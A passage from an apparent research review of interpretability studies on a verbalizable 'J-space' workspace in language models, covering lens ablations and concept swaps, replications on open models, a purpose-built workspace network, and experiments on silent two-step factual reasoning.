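Sonnets have a further complication because their rhymes have to be planned ahead. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space at the start of the next line, and ended that line with "the coming fight". When the team swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. The ablation would spare "fight" only at positions where it was a likely next token, and could remove it elsewhere. It is unclear whether this counts as damage to reasoning or as the early removal of a word the model was going to say. Nanda similarly worries that in other experiments in the paper that use sampled text, the intervention may simply steer the model towards or away from a particular word.

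The most direct test would be to ask the same TriviaQA questions with four answer options and the same MMLU questions with none. If the trivia scores recovered and the MMLU scores collapsed, format would explain most of the difference between them. Gurnee and colleagues report no such comparison. Only GSM8K appears in two versions among the fourteen tasks, and both require the model to produce the final number itself.

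### Was the damage specific to the J-space?

Removing any ten directions from every activation might hurt a model, and performance might drop first on difficult tasks. Gurnee and colleagues controlled for this on the two-step questions and the ordinary text by removing random directions over the medium range of layers, but they do not mention such a control for the fourteen tasks.

A random control ablation may look harmless only because it removes less of the activation than the lens ablation does. In a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, ten random directions contain on average only 0.2% of an activation's squared length. The ten strongest lens vectors contain more, because the team selects them for being active. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a comparison with a similar problem. A Qwen model kept 72% of its correct answers when the experiments removed the lens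 direction of the concept a question was about, and all of them when they removed the direction of an unrelated word. The choice of direction therefore matters, but an unrelated word is probably barely present in the activation, so removing it changes the activation little.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) has stricter controls. It rescales a random direction so that removing it takes exactly as much from the activation as removing the relevant concept's direction. Removing the random direction had almost no effect on performance, while removing the concept's direction clearly reduced it. The study also compares tasks that need a hidden piece of information with a control task in the same format that doesn't need it. Disabling a single MLP block lowered accuracy on the control task by 22 percentage points and left the other tasks unaffected, which shows that the control task can fail. A similar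 check on MMLU or sentiment would show whether these tasks withstand the loss of the J-space in particular or almost any disturbance of this size.

*JLence*, a small independent reproduction on open models, shows why these experiments need a control. It removed 40 fixed J-space directions from Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than Sonnet. Performance fell by 35.6% on multi-step reasoning and 17.4% on automatic tasks, similar to the pattern Gurnee and colleagues describe. Removing an equally large random subspace lowered performance by 31.8% on reasoning and 42.9% on automatic tasks, so most of the reasoning loss was not specific to the J-space. Anthropic's method differs in that it selects new vectors at each position, so this result doesn't refute the findings on Sonnet.

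*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found a more favourable result in a larger open model, Gemma 3 27B. It removed the ten strongest lens vectors and tested whether the model could still track which entity had which role. The model's score fell by 0.284, and almost all of that loss was specific to matching entities with roles. The loss was greater than under a matched random control, and it recurred with two other versions of the lens. So removing ten lens vectors can do specific damage, at least to this ability.

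For Sonnet 4.5, the evidence is strongest for the two-step questions, where the swap experiments support the same conclusion. It is weaker for summarisation and sonnets, because those tasks combine long answers, planned words and a need for coherence.

### Do grammar and reasoning use separate circuits?

The battery might also suggest a simpler division, between handling language and thinking about its content. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for such a division between formal tasks, which concern grammar and fluency, and functional tasks, such as reasoning and retrieving facts. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where there is evidence that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions it uses for reasoning.

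Researchers identified circuits for ten tasks in five language models, where a circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do the task. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another. The low overlap between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that the models have separate systems for formal and functional tasks.

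The researchers also tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another, and on this measure formal and functional tasks did separate. Formal tasks may therefore share some mechanisms that a count of common components misses. Together, the two measures suggest a partial division but no unified grammar system.

Workspace theory would roughly predict little overlap among grammatical tasks, because it assigns routine processes to their own specialised circuits. But the study can't show whether functional tasks share a workspace, because it compares circuits' components, while the J-space is a format in which components exchange information. Two circuits with no components in common could still read the same direction for "France".

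The results on the fourteen tasks don't divide neatly into formal and functional either. CoLA tests grammar, while MMLU and SQuAD require knowledge and comprehension, yet performance on all three survived the ablation. It would be useful to run the J-space ablation on the ten tasks from the circuit study. Circuit studies usually measure a single next-token prediction, so this would remove most of the differences in answer length that make Anthropic's results hard to interpret.

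## Tests by other researchers on open models and purpose-built networks

Outside researchers cannot edit Claude's activations, so they have tested the J-space results on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They have reproduced many of the readings and some of the swaps. The finding that certain tasks do not use the J-space has held up less well, at least in models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Work on small purpose-built networks also shows that ablation results can mislead. Removing a shared channel can make a task fail even when the channel only passes on a finished answer, and a network can still do a task after losing a channel it normally uses for it.

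Replicating the lens takes little data or time. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 text samples, but their comparisons suggest that ten work almost as well. Nanda fitted a rough lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four samples and eight data-centre chips.

### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda's main replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They fitted the lens to 25 samples and repeated several of the experiments on Claude:

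| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into bands | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Concepts shared between languages | Reproduced in readings and swaps |
| Words with typing errors | Reproduced |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
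| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and accepts that models keep some intermediate results in a common working memory. The failures on rhyme and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model, so they are only weak evidence against the original results.

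The two-step result raises a more specific doubt. The internal direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for "capital city", and "Beijing" might be "China" plus the same capital-city direction. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then add a general French direction to the capital-city direction without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" for "China" would still produce "Beijing", even though the model had never used France as an intermediate result.

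If this explanation were right, editing the answer should work at least as well as editing the country, and in Qwen it did. In Sonnet 4.5, editing the intermediate worked better than editing the answer in the layers where the model should represent the intermediate, which counts against the explanation for that model. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris.

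The team also found that several Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary that express whole phrases, such as "what does this mean", appeared in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous text, including crossword clues and lines of verse. Anthropic had not reported this. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun. When the team pushed its activations away from these tokens, Qwen praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Recognising a pun may therefore use the J-space, though Nanda treats the result as preliminary because a strong push can also disrupt a model generally. Ablating the same directions had little effect, so ablation alone would have suggested that they played no part.

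### Five small models from GPT-2 to Qwen3

An independent researcher looked for the J-space in much smaller models: two sizes of GPT-2 from 2019 and three Qwen3 models from 2025. One of the Qwen3 models, 1.7B-Base, had been pretrained on text but not trained further. The researcher gave each model 90 two-step questions. When a model answered correctly, the researcher checked whether the lens showed the bridge concept (the unstated intermediate answer) in the middle layers, and whether swapping that concept changed the answer to match. The researcher also used a separate set of 14 prompts to ask for a verbal report.

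| | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions answered correctly | 7 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 8 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| Bridge concept readable | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| Swap put the new answer first | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 18 of 37 |
| Valid verbal reports | 5 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
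| Valid reports readable in advance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In GPT-2, the lens showed the bridge concept on 13 of the 22 questions, but no swap changed the answer as intended. The concept may have been present without being used, perhaps because GPT-2 had memorised a direct association between the question and its answer. Zero successes in 22 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, which is far below the Qwen3 models' combined rate of 44%.

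General ability doesn't seem to explain the difference. Qwen3 0.6B answered about as few questions as the smaller GPT-2, yet three of its eight swaps worked, though these numbers are too small to be conclusive. Further training as an assistant isn't necessary, since the base model had the highest success rate. The researcher concludes that modern pretraining explains the difference, but GPT-2 and Qwen3 also differ in architecture and vocabulary, so we cannot tell which of these matters.

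The models gave 54 valid reports, and the lens showed only two of them in the middle layers beforehand. The researcher takes the last row to mean that none of these models can report what is in its own workspace. That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports, because small models may settle on such answers late or hold them in a form the lens does not read.

*J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* also found little in GPT-2. Its author first fitted the lens to only 30 text sequences, so too little data might have explained the poor readings. Refitting it with 150 sequences gave essentially the same results.

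### Selectivity in open models

Unlike these tests, *JLence* examined whether models can still do an automatic task when the J-space changes. It used four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and reproduced five of the six main findings it tested, all except selectivity.

When *JLence* swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the language as French, as Sonnet 4.5 had, but its continuation also changed into fluent French. In these models, the edit worked as a general switch from one language to the other.

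The country swaps were also not always specific to the country being replaced. Replacing "France" with "China" changed several facts together, much as it had in Sonnet 4.5. As a control, *JLence* made the same edit in a prompt about Germany, where it should have had no effect. Qwen2.5 7B passed this control. In Gemma 2 9B, "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the edit, and "Beijing" had a probability of 0.72 after it. The edit seems to have replaced any European country with China in Gemma.

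*JLence* attributes these failures to scale, because small models may use the same concept directions in nearly everything they do, so that any edit has broad effects. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic used a different method to decompose activations. Neither explanation would undermine the results on Claude, but repeating the Spanish test on a large open model would be useful. Nanda's team reports neither that test nor the broad ablation on fourteen tasks for Qwen 3.6 27B.

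*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a decision that bypassed the J-space in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. The model accepted a piece of evidence in 46.7% of cases. Replacing its activations in layers 19 to 30 reduced this to zero, as did replacing only the part of them outside the J-space. Replacing only the J-space component left acceptance between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether the component contained 5 lens vectors or 200.

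Deciding whether to accept evidence seems to require flexible judgement, so this result fits poorly with the idea that flexible tasks need the J-space. The relevant information was also fairly concentrated, since replacing the 25 most active sparse-autoencoder features in each layer produced 75% of the full effect. The model may have been using a shared representation that doesn't align with words it could say.

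Reporting and reasoning may also respond differently to edits. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeated eleven groups of Anthropic's experiments on three models, including looped models, which run the same layers several times. Swaps changed what the models reported in 69%, 80% and 98% of trials. On two-step questions, the swaps' success rates for the same models were 52%, 29% and 6%. So reasoning was hardest to change in the model whose reports were easiest to change. The paper attributes part of the problem to the lens, because a concept can persist from one loop to the next while an edit made in one loop's lens coordinates does not.

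### Swaps that come too early or too late

An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) tested a prompt that asks for the opposite of a word. Replacing "undue" with "rural" inside the model should have changed the answer from "due" to "urban", but it did so only at layers 18 to 20.

At layer 12, the lens decoded both words as formatting tokens, so its vectors did not yet identify them. From layer 21 onwards, it was too late to change the original word because the needed information had already moved to later positions in the text. *MicroLens* calls this point the handoff.

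Lens swaps failed at every layer for the pair "comfortable" and "unfold". The lens first ranked "comfortable" among its top five entries at layer 23, after the handoff in which later positions took information from the word. A researcher relying on lens swaps might instead conclude that the task bypasses the J-space.

Researchers can check a lens swap by replacing the whole activation instead of one lens direction. *MicroLens* did this with countries and their capitals, copying the activation for "Japan" over the one for "Russia". The answer was "Tokyo" when the copy was made at layer 21 or earlier, and "Moscow" when it was made at layer 22 or later. If copying the whole activation changes an answer and a lens swap at the same place does not, the model is using information there that the swap missed. If neither changes the answer, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer or position.

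### What the critics think the lens measures

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the J-lens as a first-order estimate of what the model will go on to say, reliable only for very small changes to an activation. A swap makes a large change, so researchers have to run it to find out what it does.

The lens averages over every later position in a text sample, but Yan and colleagues find that this average is made up of predictions about a few concepts a short way ahead. The lens should therefore be best at finding concepts that could soon appear in the model's output. This is compatible with Nanda's reading of Anthropic's comparisons, which is that the lens does little better than the older logit lens when limited to a single token, and that most of its advantage comes from including later ones.

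*J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* relays another objection, that the lens partly reflects how common each token is. A bias towards common words could make some readings misleading, but it would not by itself explain why an edit turns "Paris" into "Beijing". This is one reason to give swaps more weight than lists of words.

Butlin and his co-authors accept the evidence that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and how that affects everything else. A workspace as the neuroscientific theory defines it would require more, including specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast.

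They also see a selection effect. The lens finds directions that influence the model's output, so it is less surprising that these directions also have influence inside the model. Some attention heads copy J-space directions more faithfully on average than other directions, but each head might carry only part of the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache are more convinced by the analogy with the brain, and they propose a test that would help classify tasks. It uses sequences such as AAAAB. Someone who notices only which item usually follows A will expect another A after the fourth one, while someone who has learned the whole pattern will expect B. In people, the local prediction continues during sleep or coma, but learning the overall pattern depends on consciousness. If the J-space plays a similar role, ablating it should damage only predictions based on the whole pattern. Both predictions are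 a single next item, so the test would avoid the differences in answer format that complicate the fourteen-task ablation.

### A network in which every route is known

In an ordinary language model, information can reach the output by more routes than researchers can list. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) avoided this problem by building AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a small language model with 6.9 million parameters. Its modules can exchange information only through a workspace.

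AFGW answers questions about small invented worlds with four people, four objects and four locations. One module, the binding reader, has access only to records of who holds each object, and another, the location reader, only to records of where each person is. Two other modules have no access to records and only compete for the workspace. A local question such as "Where is Jeff?" needs one kind of record, while "Where is the football?" needs both, because the network must find who has the football and then where that person is.

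The network computes each token of its answer in four rounds. In every round, each module e writes a message p, and the workspace broadcasts a weighted mixture of these messages to all modules before the next round:

`b(r+1) = Σ π_e(r) · p_e(r)`

The network learns the weights π, which determine how much of each message gets through. The part that produces the answer uses only the answering module's state and what that module has retrieved from its own records, so a broadcast from the workspace can affect the answer only by affecting that module. Training rewarded correct final answers and never specified what the messages should contain.

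He and Wu trained four main models, which correctly answered 98% of new compositional questions and 99% of local ones. When the researchers cut the channel by setting every received broadcast to zero, accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on compositional questions and by at most 2.3 points on local ones. This result would be expected if only the compositional questions need the workspace.

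However, the drop in accuracy was larger than the missing information alone explains. With the channel cut, the models answered 21–27% of the compositional questions correctly, while the best possible guesser with access only to the answering module's own records would get 46–53% right. The ablation therefore also left the models unable to make good use of the information they still had. For this reason, a large drop after an ablation doesn't measure how much a task needed what the experimenter removed.

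### Where is the football?

The drop also does not show which module worked out the answer. The binding reader might send the name of the person holding the football, and the location reader might then look up where that person is, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the message might already contain the final location, so that the location reader is only a relay. Cutting the channel ruins the answer in both cases.

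To separate them, He and Wu copy a message from one run of the network into another. In the original world, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor world, Bill is in the kitchen and has the football. The network processes the original world, but He and Wu replace the binding reader's message with the one from the donor world. The question is still "Where is the football?"

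| What the location reader does with the transplanted message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and uses the original holder, Jeff | Room |
| Relays the answer from the donor world | Kitchen |
| Takes the name Bill and looks him up in its own records | Hospital |

The donor has to differ in a way that makes relaying and recombining give different answers. If Bill were in the hospital in both worlds, both would give "hospital". Many standard transplant experiments have this flaw.

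With the transplant, the models gave the recombined answer, the equivalent of "hospital", in 97% of 2,048 cases and the donor's answer in 1.0%. Without the transplant, they gave the recombined answer in 0.4%.

He and Wu then examined how the message had this effect. A module retrieves a record by forming a query, a vector that it compares with each record. If the message works by changing the location reader's query so that it looks up Bill, restoring the reader's original query should bring back the original answer, even with the transplanted message still in place. It did in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing the changed query without the transplanted message reproduced the transplant's effect equally often.

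They also tested whether one message could serve more than one module. In a variant with three receivers, which held records of locations, colours and access rights, transplanting a single message made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the transplant.

### What an ablation cannot show

He and Wu built more networks to test whether their method could detect other arrangements. In the table, "channel cut" means setting the modules' input from the workspace to zero.

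| Network | How it differs from the main AFGW models | Correct, intact | Correct, channel cut | Main effect of the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main AFGW models | – | 98% | 24% | Recombined answer in 97% of cases |
| Relay-trained | Sender can read both kinds of record; receiver's records were unreliable in training | 511 of 512 | 45 of 512 | Donor's answer in 511 of 512 |
| Matched control | Sender can read both kinds of record; receiver's records were reliable | 512 of 512 | 121 of 512 | Recombined answer in all 512 |
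| Single-reader | One module reads everything | 100% | 98% | None |
| Dual-route | A second connection joins the two readers | 71% | 68% | Recombined answer in 210 of 1,024 cases |

The relay-trained network and its control have the same architecture. While training the relay-trained network, the experimenters scrambled the receiver's relevant records, so only the sender could work out the answer. At test time, with intact records, both networks were almost perfect, and both failed when the channel was cut. A standard transplant gave the same result for both. Only the design with three possible answers showed that the relay-trained network was relaying and the control was recombining.

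In four more networks, He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records in only a quarter of the compositional training examples, and all four learned mainly to relay. When they scrambled nothing, the networks still recombined, even though one module had access to both kinds of record.

**A model that fails a task without a channel may therefore have needed that channel only to deliver a finished answer.** The ablation on Sonnet 4.5 may sometimes have removed an answer that circuits elsewhere had already computed, so the failures in translation or analogy do not show that the J-space held an intermediate result for other circuits to work on. Anthropic's exception for likely next tokens reduces this risk at the position where the model is about to answer, but not at earlier positions.

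The single-reader network shows that answering a compositional question does not necessarily require a workspace. The network had modules, competition and a broadcast, but it hardly used the broadcast for reasoning. Half of its questions required two steps, and one module performed both by feeding the result of its first retrieval into its second. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 answers.

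In this network, the output could also read the workspace directly, and with that connection cut, the network lost 405 of the 2,048 answers. Someone who ablated the entire workspace would have seen substantial damage and might have concluded that the modules were communicating through it.

In the dual-route network, cutting the workspace has the opposite problem of understating its influence. He and Wu switched off the workspace during half of the training, so the network learned to manage with a second connection. When they later cut the workspace, the two versions they trained lost only 22 and 6 answers out of 512. But transplanting a message through the workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, while random noise of the same size did so in only 3 and 2 cases.

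**A network that can still do a task after a channel is ablated may therefore normally use that channel when it is available.** This applies to the five tasks that Sonnet 4.5 could still do with much of its J-space suppressed. For example, the model might normally use its J-space to answer multiple-choice questions, but get enough information through other routes to answer them when the J-space is suppressed.

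The method of ablation also affects the results. When He and Wu replaced the workspace contents with those from an unrelated input instead of zeros, the dual-route networks lost 96 and 84 answers. The networks had learned to work with an empty workspace, but misleading contents still disrupted them. Comparing the two methods would be worthwhile on any task that seems to bypass the J-space.

### From a tiny network to a language model

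He and Wu also tried the transplant on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model with about 200 times as many parameters as AFGW. They first asked the model who owned something, and it answered with a name. The next message listed names with their locker codes and asked for that person's code. They replaced the model's layer 4 representation of the name it had written with one from a run in which somebody else was the owner.

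With the transplant, the model gave the recombined answer (the new person's code in the current list) in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. The transplant changed 72 answers in all. In 70 of these, restoring the model's original attention pattern reversed the change, and installing the new pattern alone reproduced it. Random changes of the same size passed both tests in only 2 of the 72. The transplanted name had changed where in the list the model attended, much as the transplanted message had changed the query in AFGW.

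Removing the information that later positions could retrieve from the name reduced the number of correct answers from 100 to 69 out of 128. Because the model still often answered correctly, ablation alone would again have understated the name's role.

This is encouraging evidence that the method works outside a purpose-built network, but it does not test the J-space. The shared information was a name the model had already written, and the experimenters already knew where to find it and what would use it. In a large model that answers without writing out its intermediate steps, they would first have to locate the intermediate result and the components that use it. He and Wu say their tests could apply to the J-space once researchers have identified those components.

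AFGW's percentages are not evidence of how often Claude relays or recombines, because its designers separated the modules' records and blocked the direct path from the workspace to the output. Even small changes to this design or to the training data changed the network's behaviour. The logic of the counterexamples still applies to larger networks. If accuracy and ablation cannot distinguish a relay from recombination in a network this simple, they cannot be trusted to do so in a larger one.

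The swaps on Claude are better evidence than the ablations. The same edit from "France" to "China" produced "Beijing", "Chinese" or "Asia", depending on the question, so the edit cannot have inserted a single finished answer. Nanda's alternative, in which the model simply adds a country direction to a question direction, remains possible for some of these facts.

Researchers could test the J-space more directly by using a donor prompt with a different question. Suppose the original question is about the capital of the country that makes champagne, and the donor question is about the main language of the country that built the Great Wall. If researchers transplant the donor's J-space component into the original run, the model should output "Paris" if it ignores the component, "Chinese" if it relays the donor's answer, and "Beijing" if it uses China as the new intermediate result.

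## Two-step factual questions

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs two facts, that spiders spin webs and that they have eight legs. The word "spider" isn't in the sentence, so the model has to identify this bridge concept before it can retrieve the number of legs, and it has to do both in one forward pass.

If the workspace carries intermediate results between circuits, it should carry "spider" here. But a model may also have learned to associate webs and legs directly with the number eight, and could then answer without using "spider".

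### Why the order of the layers matters

Models seem to store many facts in the MLP blocks of a few neighbouring layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why this makes two-step questions difficult. Suppose a model works out "spider" at layer 10 and stores the number of a spider's legs at layer 20. Layer 20 can then read "spider" and retrieve "8". If the leg count is stored at layer 10 instead, and the model works out "spider" only at layer 20, layer 10 has already run by the time "spider" is available.

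If models scattered facts across their layers at random, any two facts would be in the right order half of the time. So if order were the only obstacle, a model that stores both facts should correctly answer at least half of all two-step questions.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) studied this problem. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) summarises evidence from that period that models got better at multi-step questions when researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones. The copying lets the model use the layers that hold the second fact again.

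### Changing the spider to an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude models use "spider" as an intermediate step. When they swapped the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

A repeat of this experiment used 50 two-step questions, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category as the original concept. The swap made the answer matching the replacement the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the other trials, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens vectors may have matched its representations poorly.

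A successful swap might still insert the answer directly, if the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8" and the vector for "ant" a little of the one for "6". In that case, swapping the bridge concept should take effect in the same layers as swapping the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that bridge swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the bridge concept before it has computed the answer. They compared only successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, so the result provides no evidence about the questions on which swaps failed.

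The lens vectors belong to the J-space by definition, so these swaps can't show whether the rest of the activation matters too. For that, the team built a second representation of each bridge concept without the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that imply the concept in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the bridge concepts. The J-space part of this probe typically explained only 10–15% of its variance. The team swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

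| What the team swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. When the remainder changes, later layers seem to compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. When the experimenters prevent this, the effect almost disappears. So on these questions the J-space carries most of the bridge concept's influence on the answer, which is consistent with the near-total failure on two-step questions under heavy ablation.

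### A shortcut beside the two-step route

The two routes can operate together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They approximated the model's MLP blocks with 30 million simpler features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts, and drew a graph of how these features influence one another on this prompt.

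In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Experiments on the model itself supported this. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

But alongside the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut in which "Dallas" directly promotes "Austin". *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a LessWrong post, counts small wiring patterns in graphs of this kind and finds that one feature often influences another both directly and through a third.

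Both routes add to the score of the same word, so the outcome of a swap depends on which route adds more. Suppose the two-step route adds 6 points to "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. Changing Texas to California moves the 6 points to "Sacramento", which then wins 6 to 2. If the two amounts are reversed, "Austin" stays ahead after the edit, even though the model still represents Texas and the lens may still show it.

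A successful swap therefore means that the two-step route outweighs any shortcut on that question, but a shortcut may still exist. Whether a question needs the workspace also depends on which associations the model learned in training, so two questions of the same form can differ.

We can't tell from the Dallas circuit how common such shortcuts are, because it is a single case. The team also got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

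### Telling composition from a memorised pair

A right answer alone doesn't show that a model combined two facts. Its training data may have contained the two-step question, or a sentence that mentions both the starting subject and the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang et al., 2024) examines this problem. According to Balesni and colleagues, memorised answers can explain most but not all of the success researchers have observed. A more precise estimate is difficult because nobody can reliably search an entire pretraining corpus for every sentence that might reveal an answer.

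Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For another 243 pairs, the training data included only the separate facts, and the team tested the models on the corresponding two-step questions.

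The models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama still failed when it was trained to learn the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, so the order of the facts across the layers wasn't the only reason for the failure.

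Yet the models often succeeded when only one of the two facts was invented. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model often correctly answered who created Kevin's favourite language. No training document could have linked Kevin to Python's creator, so the model must have combined the facts. The models also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, but this is weaker evidence that they combined facts, because a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing together could teach a direct link between Russ and Showing.

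Tests may therefore overestimate composition if they use real facts and underestimate it if they use invented ones. A compromise is to use real facts that hardly anyone would put together. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), asks, for example, which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time.

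These methods measure how often a model combines facts to answer the questions in a set. To find out how it answered a particular question, researchers still need to intervene on the bridge concept.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of these failures in an eight-layer model trained on artificial facts. The model learned all the individual facts, but its training included two-step questions about only some of them. Afterwards it could answer a new two-step question if the second fact had already been the second step of a training question, but it failed if that fact had appeared in training only on its own.

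When a question asks directly how many legs a spider has, the lower layers find "8" and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. When the question describes the spider instead of naming it, the lower layers find "spider", and the upper layers would then have to look up the number of legs, which they did not learn to do from the direct question.

Measurements supported this. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final activation almost perfectly from the activation at layer 5, so the upper layers did little more than re-encode information that was already there. For two-step questions, the formula's predictions were much less accurate.

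The format of the bridge concept also mattered. Early in training, the model represented the same entity differently depending on which fact had led to it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting the representation produced by one fact into a question that reached the entity through a different fact. Later in training, the model answered correctly despite the replacement, and its accuracy on new two-step questions rose at about the same time. Gurnee and colleagues describe the workspace as a common format of this kind, which suggests one reason a model might develop one.

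To address this, the team made the model run the same four layers twice. The second pass can use every fact available to the first, so the order in which the layers store the facts no longer matters. With this change, the model also answered the kinds of two-step question it had failed on before.

### How many silent steps models can manage

Researchers call each lookup in such a chain a hop. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models on chains of up to six hops with reasoning switched off. They built the chains from real facts in the database Wikidata. To remove obvious shortcuts, they excluded any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked. They also checked that each model knew every fact in a chain before asking it to combine them from memory. In another version, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16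 decoy chains.

The table combines their results with Greenblatt's:

| Models | Source of the facts | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Memory | 9.7% | 3.9% | Near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 | Memory | 31% | 7% | Near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Memory | 60% | 34% | Near chance |
| DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Memory | 37–64% | – | At most 12% |
| DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Prompt | 100% | At least 94% | 81% for Kimi |

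The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In both studies, though, accuracy from memory fell steeply with each added step. Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single-step questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-step ones when it could reason in writing.

The result for Gemini 3 Pro is less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the score.

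The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without the filler, Gemini's accuracy dropped from 60% to 46% on two-step questions and from 34% to 18% on three-step questions. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions to compute at before it answers. These extra positions may let the model attempt the same lookup several times in parallel, though they don't add layers.

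Facts in the prompt may be easier to combine than facts stored in the weights, because attention can retrieve a fact from the prompt at many layers, while a stored fact may be available in only a few.

This advantage has limits. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50–60 nodes as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a neighbour of a given node, but named a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Each node had about three neighbours on average, so the models had to search several branches, whereas each step in a chain of facts has one right answer.

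Smaller models may not combine facts from the prompt at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models pretrained from scratch had to follow a link from one person to another and then retrieve a birth year, with all the facts in the prompt. Most scored near the guessing rate of 33.3%. Only ordinary transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

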